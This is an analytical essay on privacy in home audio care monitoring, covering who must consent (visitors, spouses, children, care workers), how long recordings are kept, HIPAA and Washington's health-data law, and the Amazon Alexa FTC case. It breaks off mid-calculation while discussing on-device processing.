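Advance choices let people state their wishes while they still can. Let's Talk Tech, a planning tool by Berridge and her colleagues, introduces a person with mild dementia and a care partner to location trackers, home sensors, web cameras and companion robots. The person records whether they would use each device, refuse it or accept it on conditions, and can edit the answers later. In the pilot, 29 of 33 pairs completed the study, and all but one were couples. *Let's Talk Tech* (Berridge, 2024) reports that care partners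 afterwards knew the person's preferences better and were better prepared to make decisions. The results do not show whether partners would follow those preferences years later.

Doctors could help ensure that a patient's choices are remembered. Berridge, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Sharing Patient Technology Preferences With Dementia Care Networks*, showed 32 clinicians a sample report, and 30 said they would want their own patients' reports.

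A useful document recording a person's advance choice about a microphone would name the rooms, the hours, who receives the data and the purpose. Crowther and McGregor warn that it is hard to know how specific such a document must be, because technology keeps changing. Consent to fall detection should not cover a later update that scores the person for depression.

A person may also refuse monitoring that they agreed to earlier. Suppose a woman agreed to a microphone in advance, and her representative also consented, but she now covers it with a towel whenever someone reminds her what it is. The nursing home study's rule would favour her present refusal. Without the microphone, her calls for help might go unheard, but a motion or radar sensor could still detect some falls.

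## Consent of relatives, visitors and care workers

A representative may be able to consent to a microphone on behalf of a woman with dementia, but not on behalf of a friend who visits her, so someone still has to tell the friend about it and ask whether she objects. Sensi's contract makes the care agency responsible for this, and its sample wording passes much of that responsibility to the household.

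### What Sensi's contract requires

Sensi's *Terms and Conditions* (2026), last amended on 24 March 2026, bind the business that buys the service, usually a home care agency. They make the agency "solely responsible" for obtaining any consents Sensi needs to collect personal data from the agency's staff and from "End-Users". The definition of End-Users includes individuals whose personal information the agency collects through Sensi, so it seems to cover a friend whose voice is in a clip. Sensi's *Terms and Conditions* (2025), amended in November 2025, contained the same clause.

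Sensi supplies agencies with sample texts. The agency must hold clients and staff to "materially similar" terms, report breaches to Sensi and help it enforce its rights. But in the same section, Sensi describes the samples as information only and tells the agency to consult a lawyer. Agencies can write their own versions, so some families may sign different wording.

The samples describe the same device differently. Clients read that Sensi will capture "care-related audio clips", while staff read that the devices may record nearby conversations "regardless of the conversation's nature". SYNERGY HomeCare's *In-Home Senior Monitoring Technology* tells families that Sensi protects privacy by "capturing only care-related events". These descriptions are compatible if the software selects a clip because of a care event and the clip also contains whatever people were saying at the time. The staff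 notice makes it much clearer that conversations may be recorded, but a client's friend is unlikely to see it.

A third sample, for the household's own terms, makes the user responsible for following recording laws, keeping the system out of places such as bedrooms and restrooms, and notifying people who enter. By switching on recording, the user consents "for yourself and any other person entering your premises". The sample then forbids the user, in capital letters, to record anyone's speech without that person's permission.

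The rule about rooms conflicts with Entrée Capital's description of pods in the bedroom and bathroom. A household that followed the rule would have no pod in the bathroom, where a person may fall with nobody watching. The wording, which includes locker rooms and the term "secure location" for the home, would also suit a business better than a living room where people expect to talk privately.

Under Sensi's contract with the agency, the agency must cover Sensi's costs if a visitor sues over the agency's use of the service. Sensi caps its own liability to the agency at the fees paid in the previous 12 months. The contract gives no rights to anyone outside it, including end-users, so a visitor can't use it to enforce the agency's duty to obtain consent, though she may still have rights under privacy law.

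Sensi can reasonably argue that users should be responsible for warning visitors, because it never meets the visitors and only the household knows who is coming. But users know less about the device than Sensi does, and a user with dementia may have forgotten about the pod. Sensi knows what triggers a recording and could build in an announcement or a pause button.

The contract has stricter consent rules for people who receive alerts. A daughter must agree before Sensi texts her about her mother, the agency must tell her that agreeing is not a condition of purchase, and she can end the messages by replying "STOP". A friend whose remark prompted an alert has no equivalent way to opt out. American law on automated messages, which the contract cites, probably explains the difference.

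### Whether one adult can consent for another

A host can't consent to a recording on a friend's behalf, because the friend hasn't given the host that authority by accepting an invitation to tea.

The best defence of Sensi's wording is that householders decide who enters and on what terms, so they can make recording a condition of entry. But a guest can accept that condition only if she knows about it. If the host explains the monitor and she stays, she has arguably consented for herself, and the host's statement adds nothing. If nobody tells her, the statement cannot replace her consent. The statement works better as a promise from the host to the agency, which the agency could point to if a visitor complained.

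People who enter a home knowing about the microphone may not have freely agreed to be recorded. A wife lives in the home, a child goes where his parents take him, and a care worker who stays away loses the shift. Whether recording them without their permission is a crime depends on the state.

### Partners and housemates

The wife of a man who receives care may talk near the monitoring device as much as he does, including when she phones her own doctor or complains to her sister about looking after him. She lives there, so she can't avoid the device by going home, as a guest can. She therefore has a stronger claim than a guest to refuse monitoring, and someone should ask for her consent separately from her husband's.

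For *Investigating Receptiveness to Sensing and Inference in the Home Using Sensor Proxies* (2012), Choe, Consolvo and colleagues interviewed the partners in 11 Seattle couples separately. They played each person a recording of a couple's private conversation, then a garbled version that hid most of the words. The couples also took home motion-activated lights that stood in for sensors, and kept diaries for four weeks. The researchers found that such systems caused tensions between partners, and between residents and visitors. One woman felt strongly that she didn't want sensors in her home, then remembered her late father's fall and said that monitoring would have been "a great thing". The study shows how couples reasoned about the idea, but not what older couples accept, because nobody in it was over 54 or lived with a working sensor.

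Alorini, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Unplug, Mute, Avoid*, studied 16 smart speaker users in Saudi Arabia, 14 of whom lived with family or friends. The users limited their speakers by unplugging them, muting the microphones or avoiding voice commands. Unplugging a care monitor is riskier, because a wife who does so to make a private phone call may also cut off her husband's means of calling for help.

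Her refusal does not have to end all monitoring. The couple could keep the pod out of the room where she makes calls, or use it only when he is alone. Before she gives up privacy for his safety, she should also know that Sensi's contract says the service is "not an emergency response system".

A controlling partner or relative who receives the device's clips and transcripts could misuse them to learn who visited and what the care recipient told each visitor. That would help a son who is pressing his mother for money, or a husband who wants to know whether his wife has spoken to a lawyer. *These cameras are just like the Eye of Sauron* (He, Lei and colleagues, 2026) cites research on why victims of domestic violence struggle to detect and stop abuse carried out through smart devices. The obstacles include opaque devices, shared ownership and weak legal support.

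Because a care monitor has a legitimate purpose, a victim of abuse by a relative can seem to be refusing help if she objects to it. The monitor may also deprive her of the chance to tell a nurse about the abuse in private. Sending alerts to an agency first might help if its staff recognise the abuse, but they might also forward a clip to the abuser if that relative is the family contact. Before installation, someone independent of the family should talk to the care recipient outside the home and ask who must not receive recordings.

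### Children and guests

Parents can usually consent for a young child because the law gives them authority over the child and a duty to protect the child's interests. A grandmother who has a monitor does not normally have that authority over her grandson. Sensi's phrase "any other person" includes him and any school friend he brings along, whose parents may not know about the device.

Older children should have their own say in whether they are recorded. *They Didn't Buy Their Smart TV to Watch Me with the Kids* (Abu-Salma, Choy et al., 2025) cites interviews in which teenagers wanted smart doorbells and locks to collect less data than their parents wanted. A 15-year-old who sits with her grandfather after school may confide in him because her parents are not there. She may object to an agency receiving that conversation even if her parents have given permission.

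Adult guests can speak for themselves but often don't. In research that Abu-Salma and colleagues review, hosts and guests both held the host mostly responsible for a guest's privacy, but guests were more aware of how awkward it is to ask. People who imagined visiting a home with smart devices generally didn't expect the owner to mention the devices, even if they would have liked to be told. A host therefore can't take a guest's silence as agreement.

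### Care workers

A care worker may spend whole shifts near the audio monitor, and she could lose her job if she objects to it. Abu-Salma and colleagues interviewed 25 American nannies and 16 parents who employed nannies. Most of the parents said they would not be inclined to hire a nanny who objected to a camera, and some wondered what such a person was trying to get away with. Some nannies avoided asking about cameras because they feared seeming suspicious, while some parents took the silence to mean that nannies didn't care. Most of the parents said a question wouldn't have bothered them, so a parent could have cleared up the misunderstanding by raising the subject first.

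Most of the nannies were comfortable with their employers' smart speakers because the employers had not bought them to watch the nanny. They would not necessarily accept a care monitor. Sensi promises agencies insights into how care workers and clients get on, so monitoring the worker is part of what it sells, and for her the pod is more like an indoor camera than an Alexa speaker.

He and colleagues interviewed 18 domestic workers in Britain about smart cameras and speakers. Some said that agencies favoured the employers who paid them and offered workers no guidance on privacy. Contracts used vague terms such as "CCTV", which could cover a camera that also analyses sound. Some migrant workers felt unable to refuse work in a heavily monitored home because they might lose their visa or future placements, and the researchers call such consent "largely nominal". One worker found a previous worker's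 name still stored on a smart speaker and wondered what the device would keep about her. One employer did move a camera out of a bedroom after a worker complained. The researchers did not interview employers or agencies.

Sensi relies on agencies to obtain their own workers' consent, which is awkward given these findings. Its sample staff notice, which an agency can put in a consent form or a privacy policy, tells workers that the devices may record them but doesn't say how to decline.

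The imbalance is greater in Jordan, where migrant domestic workers need an employer's written approval to change jobs. In *Regulation, Power, and the Compliance Paradox*, Albayaydh, Flechais and Zhao (2026) compared 30 interviews from 2022 with 28 from 2025, after Jordan passed a data protection law. Employers mostly justified monitoring as a safety measure in 2022, but in 2025 they often argued that the law did not forbid it. "Nobody asked me," one worker said of a camera. Twelve of the 28 people interviewed in 2025 were new and homes had acquired more devices, so the study can't show that the law caused the change. It does show that employers can use a privacy law to defend monitoring if nobody enforces the law inside homes.

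American care workers were also worried about their jobs. *We Are the Dirty Hands* (Green, Ruth and colleagues, 2026) reports on workshops held in 2024, in which 18 home care aides and six nursing assistants from care facilities discussed an imaginary system of home sensors, a voice assistant and an app for caregivers. One aide asked, unprompted, whether it would take away her job, and another thought it would reduce stress but also hours. Aides also expected to have to explain the system to reluctant clients. One recalled a client asking "what are you recording?" about an earlier device. If a client asked this about Sensi, the worker would have to answer for a device she hadn't chosen. All the aides were Pacific Islanders, and the system was more elaborate than a microphone, so other care workers might have different concerns.

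Earlier research found similar unease about monitoring. Professional caregivers in *Mapping Ethical Blind Spots in the Use of New Technologies* felt mistrusted and assessed. *The Ethical, Care, and Client-Caregiver Relationship Impacts*, a 2023 study, quotes a caregiver who described a digital medication list that reported late signatures. Workers with too many reports could lose the authority to give medicines.

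Many American home care workers already have to verify their visits to clients electronically. According to ICCR, a coalition of investors, a 2016 federal law requires this for personal care paid for by Medicaid, the public health programme for people on low incomes. OnLabor, a blog on labour issues, reports that the verification apps use GPS to check the worker's location. An audio monitoring pod also records what the worker says in the home.

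Secrecy makes the problem worse, even if nobody is recording. Parakul, in *Immigrant domestic workers are being recorded on the job (Part 1)*, describes a New York nanny who is certain she is being secretly recorded, because parents bring up things she talked about earlier, in one case at a playground. She has found cameras hidden in pens and Christmas ornaments, so her suspicion is understandable. A child could also have repeated her words, though she says there isn't always time for that. Unless employers disclose their devices, she can't tell which explanation is right.

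An agency can have good reasons to monitor a home, but it shouldn't describe a worker's signature as free consent if the alternative is losing work. It could make refusal realistic by offering the same hours in a home without audio monitoring. If it has no such home, a written limit on how it uses the recordings would protect the worker more than a consent form. For example, the agency could agree to use recordings to investigate an injury, but not to discipline a worker for what she said on a private call.

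### When a recording protects someone

Care recipients can be victims of theft, neglect or violence, sometimes by a person who would have to agree to the recording. Someone with dementia may be unable to report the abuse or may not be believed. This is a strong objection to letting every worker and relative veto recording, because an abuser would use the veto.

Recordings can protect workers too. Many of the nannies in Abu-Salma and colleagues' study thought a camera could clear them if a child got hurt. One felt more relaxed in a home without cameras but "more protected" in a home with them. A few thought sound would be worth the loss of privacy because it could clarify what had happened. Participants in Green and colleagues' study expected sensors to document difficult working conditions but also to make their own behaviour easier to misread.

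How much a care monitor would help depends on what it saves. One nanny valued cameras because they could give "the whole context", but a short clip that begins with a shout leaves out what led to it. Suppose a worker is washing a man with dementia who shouts "You're hurting me" whenever anyone lifts his stiff arm. A clip of the shout might lead an agency to suspect abuse. The monitor would also save no clip of a silent theft. The agency controls the recordings, and He et al. warn that employers can use them selectively against workers. A worker facing an accusation therefore needs access to everything the device saved from that shift, including clips that support her account.

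### What care-home laws require

Relatives want cameras in nursing homes to detect abuse, but residents often share rooms. Illinois, Texas and Minnesota let residents install monitoring devices in their rooms but require the consent of any roommate.

Under the Illinois law, in force since 2016, the resident and any roommate must consent in writing on a state form. Either can set conditions, such as turning the camera off while someone washes or dresses, or banning sound recording, and either can withdraw consent later. If a new roommate arrives, monitoring must stop until that person consents. If a roommate refuses, the care home must try to accommodate the resident who wants the device, for example by offering one of them a different room.

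The law also lets a representative consent for a resident who can't understand the decision, if a physician confirms that the resident can't understand it and the resident hasn't objected. The representative must first explain the device to the resident in front of a staff member and ask whether the resident wants it. A refusal counts even if it is nonverbal.

A sign at the door notifies visitors and staff of the monitoring, but they cannot veto it. The table compares these rules with Sensi's sample wording for private homes.

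| Person | Illinois care home | Private home, Sensi's sample wording |
|---|---|---|
| Someone who shares the space | Must consent in writing and can set conditions | User notifies them and consents for them |
| Visitor | Sign | User notifies them and consents for them |
| Care worker | Sign | Notice or consent form from the agency |

The law sensibly gives the most control to the people who have to live with the device. It gives less to care workers, who may be in the room far longer than any visitor. Minnesota puts even more weight on detecting abuse, and under certain conditions lets a resident who fears retaliation start recording before telling the care home.

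These laws rarely reach private homes because they regulate licensed facilities. They rely on a manager who can keep the forms, put up signs and find another room, and on a state that can inspect the facility. A private home has no such manager, and changing roommates can't resolve a disagreement between spouses. An agency could still follow much of the process by obtaining a partner's written consent, recording any conditions, and asking for consent again when somebody moves in.

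Agencies face the reverse problem when clients install their own devices. *Patient Surveillance Systems in the Home* (2025), an anonymous post on a forum for home care providers, asked how agencies protect employees' privacy in homes with active video and audio recording. The roommate laws wouldn't answer this question, although one post can't show how common it is.

### Four protections in one visit

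In a hypothetical case, a woman called Joan has a Sensi pod in her living room. A friend visits with her seven-year-old grandson while a care worker is there. The friend talks about her own hospital appointment, and this kind of talk can trigger a recording.

A sign on the front door might warn a visiting friend, though she could take "audio monitoring in use" to mean a burglar alarm. If a card beside the device stated that it may send conversations to a named agency, she might wait to share her news until they were out on a walk. A child probably wouldn't understand either notice, and neither would reduce how much the device saves. A sign outside also reveals to strangers that someone vulnerable may live there.

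If Joan explains the pod herself, her friend can ask who receives the clips. But Joan has to remember to warn every visitor as she welcomes them. The care worker could do it for her, though this would give the worker another task. He et al. suggest that devices make a sound when analysis begins, which would not depend on anyone's memory. If Joan had dementia, however, an unexplained noise several times a day might frighten her.

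A guest mode would reduce what the pod collects. *Investigating Bystander Privacy in Chinese Smart Home Apps* (2026) found that the apps it examined gave bystanders little consideration. It recommends letting owners suspend collection during visits, asking guests to opt in, and letting bystanders request deletion. Sensi's terms don't mention a guest mode. Pausing the pod from three to five would leave two of the week's 168 hours unmonitored, about 1.2%, and two adults would be there to call an ambulance. The pause would need a timer, because Joan might forget to end it.

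Pausing the pod whenever a care worker is present would have much greater drawbacks. With eight hours of care a day, the pod would miss a third of the week, including any mistreatment during those hours. A guest mode would also help a visitor who intended to rob Joan.

A veto would let the friend require Joan to switch off the pod or talk somewhere else. But the friend might find it too awkward to object, and the care worker might fear losing the shift for objecting. Keeping one room free of microphones would help both of them without requiring either to object. The friend could suggest having tea in the kitchen, and the worker could make a private call there. Someone should first test whether the living-room pod picks up speech from the kitchen when the door is closed.

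## What is stored, for how long, and who can use it

Suppose Joan's friend stays in the living room and talks about her hospital appointment, and the pod saves a 15-second clip. By the evening, what she said may exist in several forms on different organisations' computers. If she later asks Joan to delete "the recording", Joan has to pass the request to the agency, which holds the account, and the agency may be able to remove only some of the copies.

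### The copies one clip leaves behind

If the pod has a rolling buffer, the buffer holds the first copy of the audio for a few seconds. Amazon's speakers buffer very little. According to Amazon's *Alexa, Echo Devices, and Your Privacy*, the audio a speaker sends includes a fraction of a second from before the wake word.

The pod then sends the clip to Sensi's servers, so Sensi holds the raw audio. Sensi tells families they can turn the system off at any time. Turning it off stops new recordings but does not erase old ones.

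Software then produces derived data from the audio, such as a transcript, an event label and perhaps a mood score. If this data is stored in a separate database, deleting the audio clip won't delete it unless engineers have linked the two. Amazon's retention rules depend on the type of derived data. If a customer chooses not to save voice recordings, Amazon deletes any Voice ID on the account but keeps transcripts for 30 days after the last request in a conversation.

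People also listen to some clips. Amazon says people review "an extremely small sample" of Alexa interactions to find mistakes, such as mistaking a question about the weather in Austin for one about Boston. It gives no percentage. Sensi says its platform "doesn't require any human intervention", but its sample wording for households lets it use recordings for "any reasonable quality assurance purposes", broad enough to let employees listen. A reviewer who corrects a transcript creates another copy of the words.

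The public learned mostly from journalists that people review voice assistant recordings. Bloomberg reported in April 2019 that Amazon had thousands of people around the world listening to Alexa recordings. In July the Belgian broadcaster VRT obtained more than 1,000 Google Assistant recordings from a contractor, and in 153 of them nobody had clearly said the wake phrase. The Guardian reported the same month that Apple's contractors regularly heard confidential medical conversations in Siri recordings. Apple later made human review opt-in, and Amazon let customers opt out.

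Once a clip is sent out with an alert, the company may no longer control every copy. When an Echo speaker detects a smoke alarm, it sends a message to the customer's phone that includes a recording of the sound, according to Amazon's *Sound Detection FAQs*. If an agency forwards the clip of Joan's friend to Joan's daughter, the daughter has a copy that Sensi cannot delete.

The agency may also summarize the clip in Joan's care notes. State rules often require agencies to keep client records for years, so the note can long outlast the audio. If the software has attributed the friend's words to Joan, deleting the clip also destroys the evidence that the note is wrong.

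Engineers back up whole databases so that they can recover from a failure. A deleted clip stays in these backups until newer ones replace them. It can return to the live system if someone restores an old backup without repeating the deletions made since.

Training is the hardest use of recordings to undo. When a company trains a neural network on thousands of clips, each clip slightly changes the same set of numbers, so the company can't remove an objecting speaker's clip by deleting one part of the network. The sure way to remove the clip's influence is to train the network again without it. Amazon says that it may keep using systems trained on a customer's data after deleting the data, and that deletion may not cover copies it has separated from the customer's identity.

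Sensi says in *Care Unfiltered* that its model is "trained exclusively on care-relevant events", and concludes that "no ambient personal content passes through". This does not follow, because a friend's hospital appointment, for example, is both care-relevant and private.

Sensi's *Terms and Conditions* give the company a perpetual licence to improve its models using recordings and transcripts from an AI agent that makes sales calls for care agencies. That agent is a separate product from home monitoring, and the licence does not cover audio from the home.

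### Published retention rules

Alexa is the only one of the five products in the table with published retention periods in days or months. According to Google's privacy guide for its Nest home devices, users can delete stored recordings at any time, but the guide doesn't include a retention period for recordings that users don't delete.

| Product | Source and date | How long the company keeps audio | What may remain after deletion |
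|---|---|---|---|
| Sensi | Terms, 24 March 2026; HIPAA addendum, May 2023 | No period stated; at the end of some contracts, Sensi returns or destroys health data "if it is feasible" | Not stated |
| Amazon Alexa | Privacy FAQ, undated | Customer can choose 18 months, 3 months or no saving, or delete by hand | Records of Alexa's actions, transcripts attached to feedback, trained systems |
| Google Nest | Privacy guide, undated | No period stated; user can delete | Not stated |
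| JubileeTV | Article by an executive | Until the analysis of a call is complete | Scores that relatives have received |
| Limitless Pendant (off sale since December 2025) | Help page | Depended mainly on the owner | Possibly AI that Limitless trained on it |

Sensi's data protection terms refer readers to a separate privacy policy. When a contract ends, each side must return or destroy the other's confidential information, but the terms define that term as proprietary business, technical or similar information. A recording of a client coughing does not clearly fit that definition. An agency that wants a limit on how long data is kept should therefore have its own contract specify a number of days each for audio, transcripts and scores.

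The available retention periods also matter less if most people never choose one. Tom's Guide's *How to see and delete Alexa's recordings of you* gives Alexa's default setting as "Save recordings until I delete them". An older person who keeps that default and forgets to delete recordings could accumulate years of them.

A policy on "audio" may not cover the text of what was said. Google, for example, promises not to use audio recordings to personalise advertising, but it may use the text of what someone asks its Assistant, even though a question about incontinence pads is just as revealing in text.

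Companies can also withdraw a setting after people have bought the device. Until March 2025, some Echo owners could choose "Do Not Send Voice Recordings", which kept the processing of their recordings on the speaker. Amazon told them by email that the option would end on 28 March because new generative AI features relied on its cloud, as Malwarebytes' *Amazon disables privacy option* (2025) reports. The email went to people who had turned the setting on, according to Jackson (2025), in *Do You Hear What I Hear?*

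Removing the option to keep recordings from being sent to Amazon probably affected few homes. BGR's *You Can No Longer Stop Alexa From Sending Voice Recordings To Amazon* says the option existed on only three Echo models, and only for American users who spoke to them in English. Amazon pointed out that customers could still choose not to save recordings, but that setting takes effect only after the audio has reached Amazon, so it doesn't help people who don't want to send audio at all. Sensi can also change its product, since its terms let it modify its dashboard and app without notice.

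### The case over children's Alexa recordings

The US Department of Justice sued Amazon in May 2023 on behalf of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the federal consumer protection agency. The *Complaint for Permanent Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Relief* (2023) accused Amazon of breaking the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act (COPPA) and of deceiving adults about data deletion. COPPA rules forbid online services from keeping personal information from children under 13 longer than reasonably necessary. Amazon settled without admitting or denying the allegations.

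More than 800,000 children had their own Alexa profiles, each with a name, birth date and gender. By default, Amazon kept these children's recordings and transcripts indefinitely, even if a child had not used the profile for years. In September 2019, two months after the FTC first demanded information, Amazon began to offer automatic deletion after 3 or 18 months, but indefinite storage remained the default.

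Deletion failed partly because Amazon handled audio recordings and their transcripts separately. Until mid-2019, when a parent deleted a recording, Amazon deleted only the audio. It kept the transcript in other data stores and could use it to improve its products. The play button and the text disappeared from the parent's screen, which suggested that Amazon had deleted both the audio and the transcript.

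Location data from the Alexa app survived for a different reason: Amazon had copies in secondary stores that deletion requests did not reach. According to the Department of Justice, Amazon discovered the problem in February 2018, wrongly marked it as corrected that October, and learned in April 2019 that it wasn't. It took corrective action in September 2019 but kept finding new deletion errors until early 2022. If Amazon could lose track of copies for four years, a smaller company could too, so a family should ask for a list of every place a clip goes, as well as a delete button.

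Between August 2018 and September 2019, 30,000 Amazon employees could open Alexa users' recordings, and about half of them had no business reason to.

The court approved the settlement, according to the Department of Justice's *Amazon Agrees to Injunctive Relief and $25 Million Civil Penalty*. The $25 million penalty equalled about 35 minutes of Amazon's revenue, based on the complaint's figure of $380 billion a year. Amazon must also delete what it collected through any child's profile that goes unused for 18 months, unless a parent asks to keep it, and must honour requests to delete voice recordings and location data.

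The Department of Justice's *Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction, Civil Penalty Judgment, and Other Relief* (2023) is weaker on trained models. Amazon may not use deleted recordings to create or improve a "data product", which the order defines as any model, inference or other tool that Amazon developed from the data. Amazon may still use the data products it had already made, even though Samuel Levine, then head of consumer protection at the FTC, said that COPPA does not let companies keep children's data forever, "and certainly not to train their algorithms".

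On the same day, the FTC announced a settlement with a stricter remedy, which required Ring, Amazon's home camera company, to delete models and algorithms derived from videos it had unlawfully reviewed.

COPPA, the children's privacy law, would do little for most people a care monitor picks up. It may not even protect the seven-year-old in Joan's living room, because it applies only to services directed at children and to operators who know they are collecting a child's data. The ban on deceiving consumers is more useful because it has no age limit. The FTC could bring a similar case if a monitoring company promised to delete an 86-year-old's recordings but secretly kept the transcripts.

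### When HIPAA applies

Whether HIPAA protects a recording depends on who holds it as well as on what it contains. The law applies to covered entities, which are health insurers, clearinghouses that process claims, and health care providers that send certain transactions electronically, such as bills to an insurer. A home health agency that sends nurses and bills Medicare is a covered entity. An agency whose workers cook, clean and help with bathing, and whose clients pay out of pocket, usually isn't. An agency that bills Medicaid for personal care may be one, depending on whether the service counts as health care.

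HIPAA applies to a technology supplier that handles health information on behalf of a covered entity, as a "business associate". Sensi publishes a contract for this purpose, the *Business Associate Addendum*, but it applies only if the agency is a covered entity. HIPAA could therefore protect one client's clips but not a neighbour's, even if both have identical pods that send clips to the same servers. Sensi describes itself as "HIPAA certified", but this doesn't show whether a particular client's clips are protected, and the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) does not issue or recognise such certificates.

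Where the addendum applies, it requires Sensi to use the minimum information necessary, log security incidents and report breaches to the agency. It also bars Sensi from using the agency's data for any purpose the two have not expressly agreed to, even after removing names. When the contract ends, Sensi must return or destroy the health information it holds, or tell the agency in writing if that is not feasible.

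These terms could still allow wide use of the recordings, because the agency and Sensi decide what to agree to. The addendum also permits "data aggregation", which HHS's *Model Business Associate Agreement* defines as combining information from several covered entities to analyse their operations. The client is not a party to the addendum and gets no rights under it. If the agency had to enforce it, Israeli law would apply and the case would go to a court in Tel Aviv.

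HIPAA sets no maximum period for keeping health information. Patients can ask to see and correct their records, but the law gives them no general right to have them deleted. A care recipient whose agency is a covered entity may therefore have less power to delete an embarrassing clip than an Alexa customer.

Health systems that run their own home programmes are generally covered entities, and their monitoring can include people other than the patient. Ochsner, a Louisiana health system, tells customers of its home programme that it collects information about "monitored household residents" as well as each user.

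### What Washington's law adds

Washington's My Health My Data Act covers much of what HIPAA leaves out. The Washington State Legislature's *Chapter 19.373 RCW* (2023) exempts health information that HIPAA protects, and it regulates businesses, including small ones, that decide how to use the health data of people in the state. Suppliers outside Washington must also comply if they process data for such a business, according to Washington State's *My Health My Data FAQ* (2025). The act would therefore apply to a company in another state that analysed a Seattle home's audio for a regulated business, even on its own servers.

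The act's definition of health data includes inferences, so it covers a depression score that software computes from a chat about the weather. A business may collect such data without consent only as needed to provide something the person concerned has requested. Joan may have requested monitoring, but a visiting friend has not, so the business would need the friend's own consent to collect information about her appointment. Sharing data generally needs separate consent, and selling it needs a signed authorisation.

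The right to deletion is also unusually broad. On request, a business must delete a person's health data from its records, including backups, though it may take up to six months to delete the backups. It must also pass the request on to everyone it has shared the data with, and they must delete the data too. Because inferences count as health data, the right should cover transcripts and mood scores about the person's health as well as the audio. It is less clear whether the right covers a trained model, which may no longer contain anything that a court would link to one person.

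Joan's friend would have trouble using this right. Her words may be stored under "unknown speaker" or under Joan's name, and the company can refuse a request if it can't confirm who is making it. To find every clip of her, the company might ask for a voice sample and compute a voiceprint, which would give it more data about her than it had before. Searching by the date and time of her visit would be safer, provided the agency checked with Joan that she was there.

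Sensi's contract lists the Washington act among the laws that require agencies to obtain consent. A small agency might still assume that Sensi's HIPAA compliance is enough, but the two laws cover different records.

### Police, courts, breaches and buyers

Police in Bentonville, Arkansas, investigated a man's death in a hot tub in 2015 and obtained a warrant for recordings from the homeowner's Echo. Amazon resisted, arguing that what people say to Alexa has constitutional protection. It handed over the recordings in 2017 after the homeowner, James Bates, agreed. Prosecutors later dropped the murder charge against him. In 2018 a New Hampshire judge ordered Amazon to produce two days of recordings from an Echo in a house where two women had died violently.

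Those speakers were supposed to save only commands. A care monitor that saves arguments and cries of pain would hold much more that interests the police, who could ask either the agency or the supplier for it. HIPAA allows a covered agency to comply with a warrant or court order and to report suspected abuse. Companies sometimes give police data without a warrant. Amazon told a senator in July 2022 that Ring had given police footage 11 times that year without the owner's consent, in what it considered emergencies.

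Recordings can also become evidence in civil cases. A son seeking guardianship of his mother might request clips in which she sounded confused. To respond, she might need recordings of the many more hours when she sounded lucid, but an event-triggered monitor would have saved few of them. Once an agency expects a lawsuit, it normally has to preserve relevant recordings, even if it would otherwise have deleted them the next day under its own rules.

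Breaches may involve a company's own staff, outsiders or a mistake. In the Ring case, the FTC alleged that any employee or contractor could watch customers' private videos and that poor security let hackers take over accounts and cameras. Ring agreed to pay $5.8 million in refunds, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Amazon will pay $25 million in FTC child data-privacy fine*. In Germany in 2018, a man who asked Amazon for his own data received about 1,700 Alexa recordings of a stranger. The magazine *c't* identified the stranger from what people said in the recordings, so removing his name from the files would not have protected him.

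None of these cases involved a care monitor, but recordings from one could do more damage because they may reveal when a frail person is alone, whether she is confused and where she keeps her medication.

Data can also pass to a new owner when a company is sold, as Limitless customers found when Meta bought the company. Kintsugi's depression models, which were trained on people's voices, remained after the company closed. The genetic testing company 23andMe filed for bankruptcy in March 2025, and a court approved the sale of its customers' data along with the business.

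Sentrics, which supplies technology to senior living communities, warns in its *Privacy Policy* that it may sell personal information as an asset in a bankruptcy. It promises only "reasonable efforts to try to require" the buyer to follow the existing policy. Sensi's terms let it end an agency's contract if either of them merges or is sold, but that clause does not specify what would happen to the recordings. Washington's act requires a signed authorisation for the sale of health data, but it does not count a transfer in a merger or bankruptcy as a sale if the buyer follows the act.

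### How long each reason justifies

A company's stock of recordings grows in proportion to how long it keeps them. The imaginary monitor that makes about nine false triggers a day produces 4.32 minutes of unintended recording daily. If the company keeps everything for *T* days, the unintended audio in storage levels off at

4.32 × *T* minutes.

If a system saves about 4.3 minutes of audio a day, it will hold about half an hour of recordings with a seven-day limit, six and a half hours with a 90-day limit, and more than 39 hours with an 18-month limit. With no limit, the total keeps growing. A breach or a warrant could expose everything stored, so the operator needs a reason for each extra month it keeps recordings.

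Audio kept for checking alerts needs the shortest storage period. Someone at the agency has to hear the sound that triggered the alert to decide whether to send help, which should take minutes. A relative who misses an alert on Friday might want to listen on Monday. Keeping the recording for seven days would cover nearly all such cases, and after that a written note such as "dropped the remote control" is enough. The monitor also needs a baseline of the home's usual sounds, but it can store that as numbers and delete the audio.

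Investigating abuse or theft justifies a longer retention period, because people often discover them late. A daughter who visits once a month may not see a bruise until it has nearly faded, and a family may not notice missing money until the next bank statement. Keeping recordings for 60 to 90 days would allow for both. If somebody complained within that time, the agency could keep the relevant clips until the investigation ended and delete the rest on schedule.

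A 90-day limit leaves three months of clips for a prying relative or manager to search. The agency could reduce that risk by locking clips after the first week, opening them only for a written complaint and keeping a log of who listened. If a client was too frightened to speak for a year, the clips would still be deleted before she complained. But a company that kept everything for a year to help her would also keep every other client's conversations, most of which would never help anyone.

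Amazon said it kept children's recordings to respond to commands, let parents review the recordings, and improve accuracy. The last purpose has no natural end, since software can always get better. The government replied that responding to a command takes a few seconds. It also rejected indefinite storage for the other two purposes, but gave no argument about how long they require.

Developers have a fair case for keeping some recordings for years. Speech training data includes few recordings of older people, and engineers who update a fall detector need to test the new version on the same sounds as the old one. If a company deleted all recordings after 90 days, it might not notice that an update had made the detector worse for people with weak voices.

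However, that justifies keeping audio from only a sample of households. If 300 households each gave 100 clips, the developer would have the roughly 30,000 needed to support a claimed error rate as low as 0.01%. Households could consent to this separately from the monitoring, for a fixed number of years, or refuse without losing the service. Everyone audible in a clip would also have to agree, so the developer would do best to leave out any clip in which a visitor can be heard.

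## Technical ways to record less

A retention limit applies only to audio that a company already has. Engineers can also design a monitor to send the company less. They can analyse sound inside the home, remove speech, hide clues about the speaker, record one willing person or replace the microphone with another sensor. Most of these methods also make the monitor worse at detecting some kinds of trouble.

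### Sending alerts instead of audio

A device that does all its processing in the home runs its classifier on a rolling buffer of the last few seconds of sound. If the classifier detects a fall, the device sends a short message such as "possible fall, bathroom, 14:02". Otherwise it sends nothing. The newest Apple Watches detect sirens, alarms and doorbells in roughly this way, and Apple says all the processing happens on the watch and the wearer's iPhone.

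This design greatly reduces the data that leaves the home. The microphone that Potamitis put in a Greek bedroom takes 16,000 measurements a second. At two bytes each, a full day comes to

16,000 × 2 × 86,400 ≈ 2.8 billion bytes,

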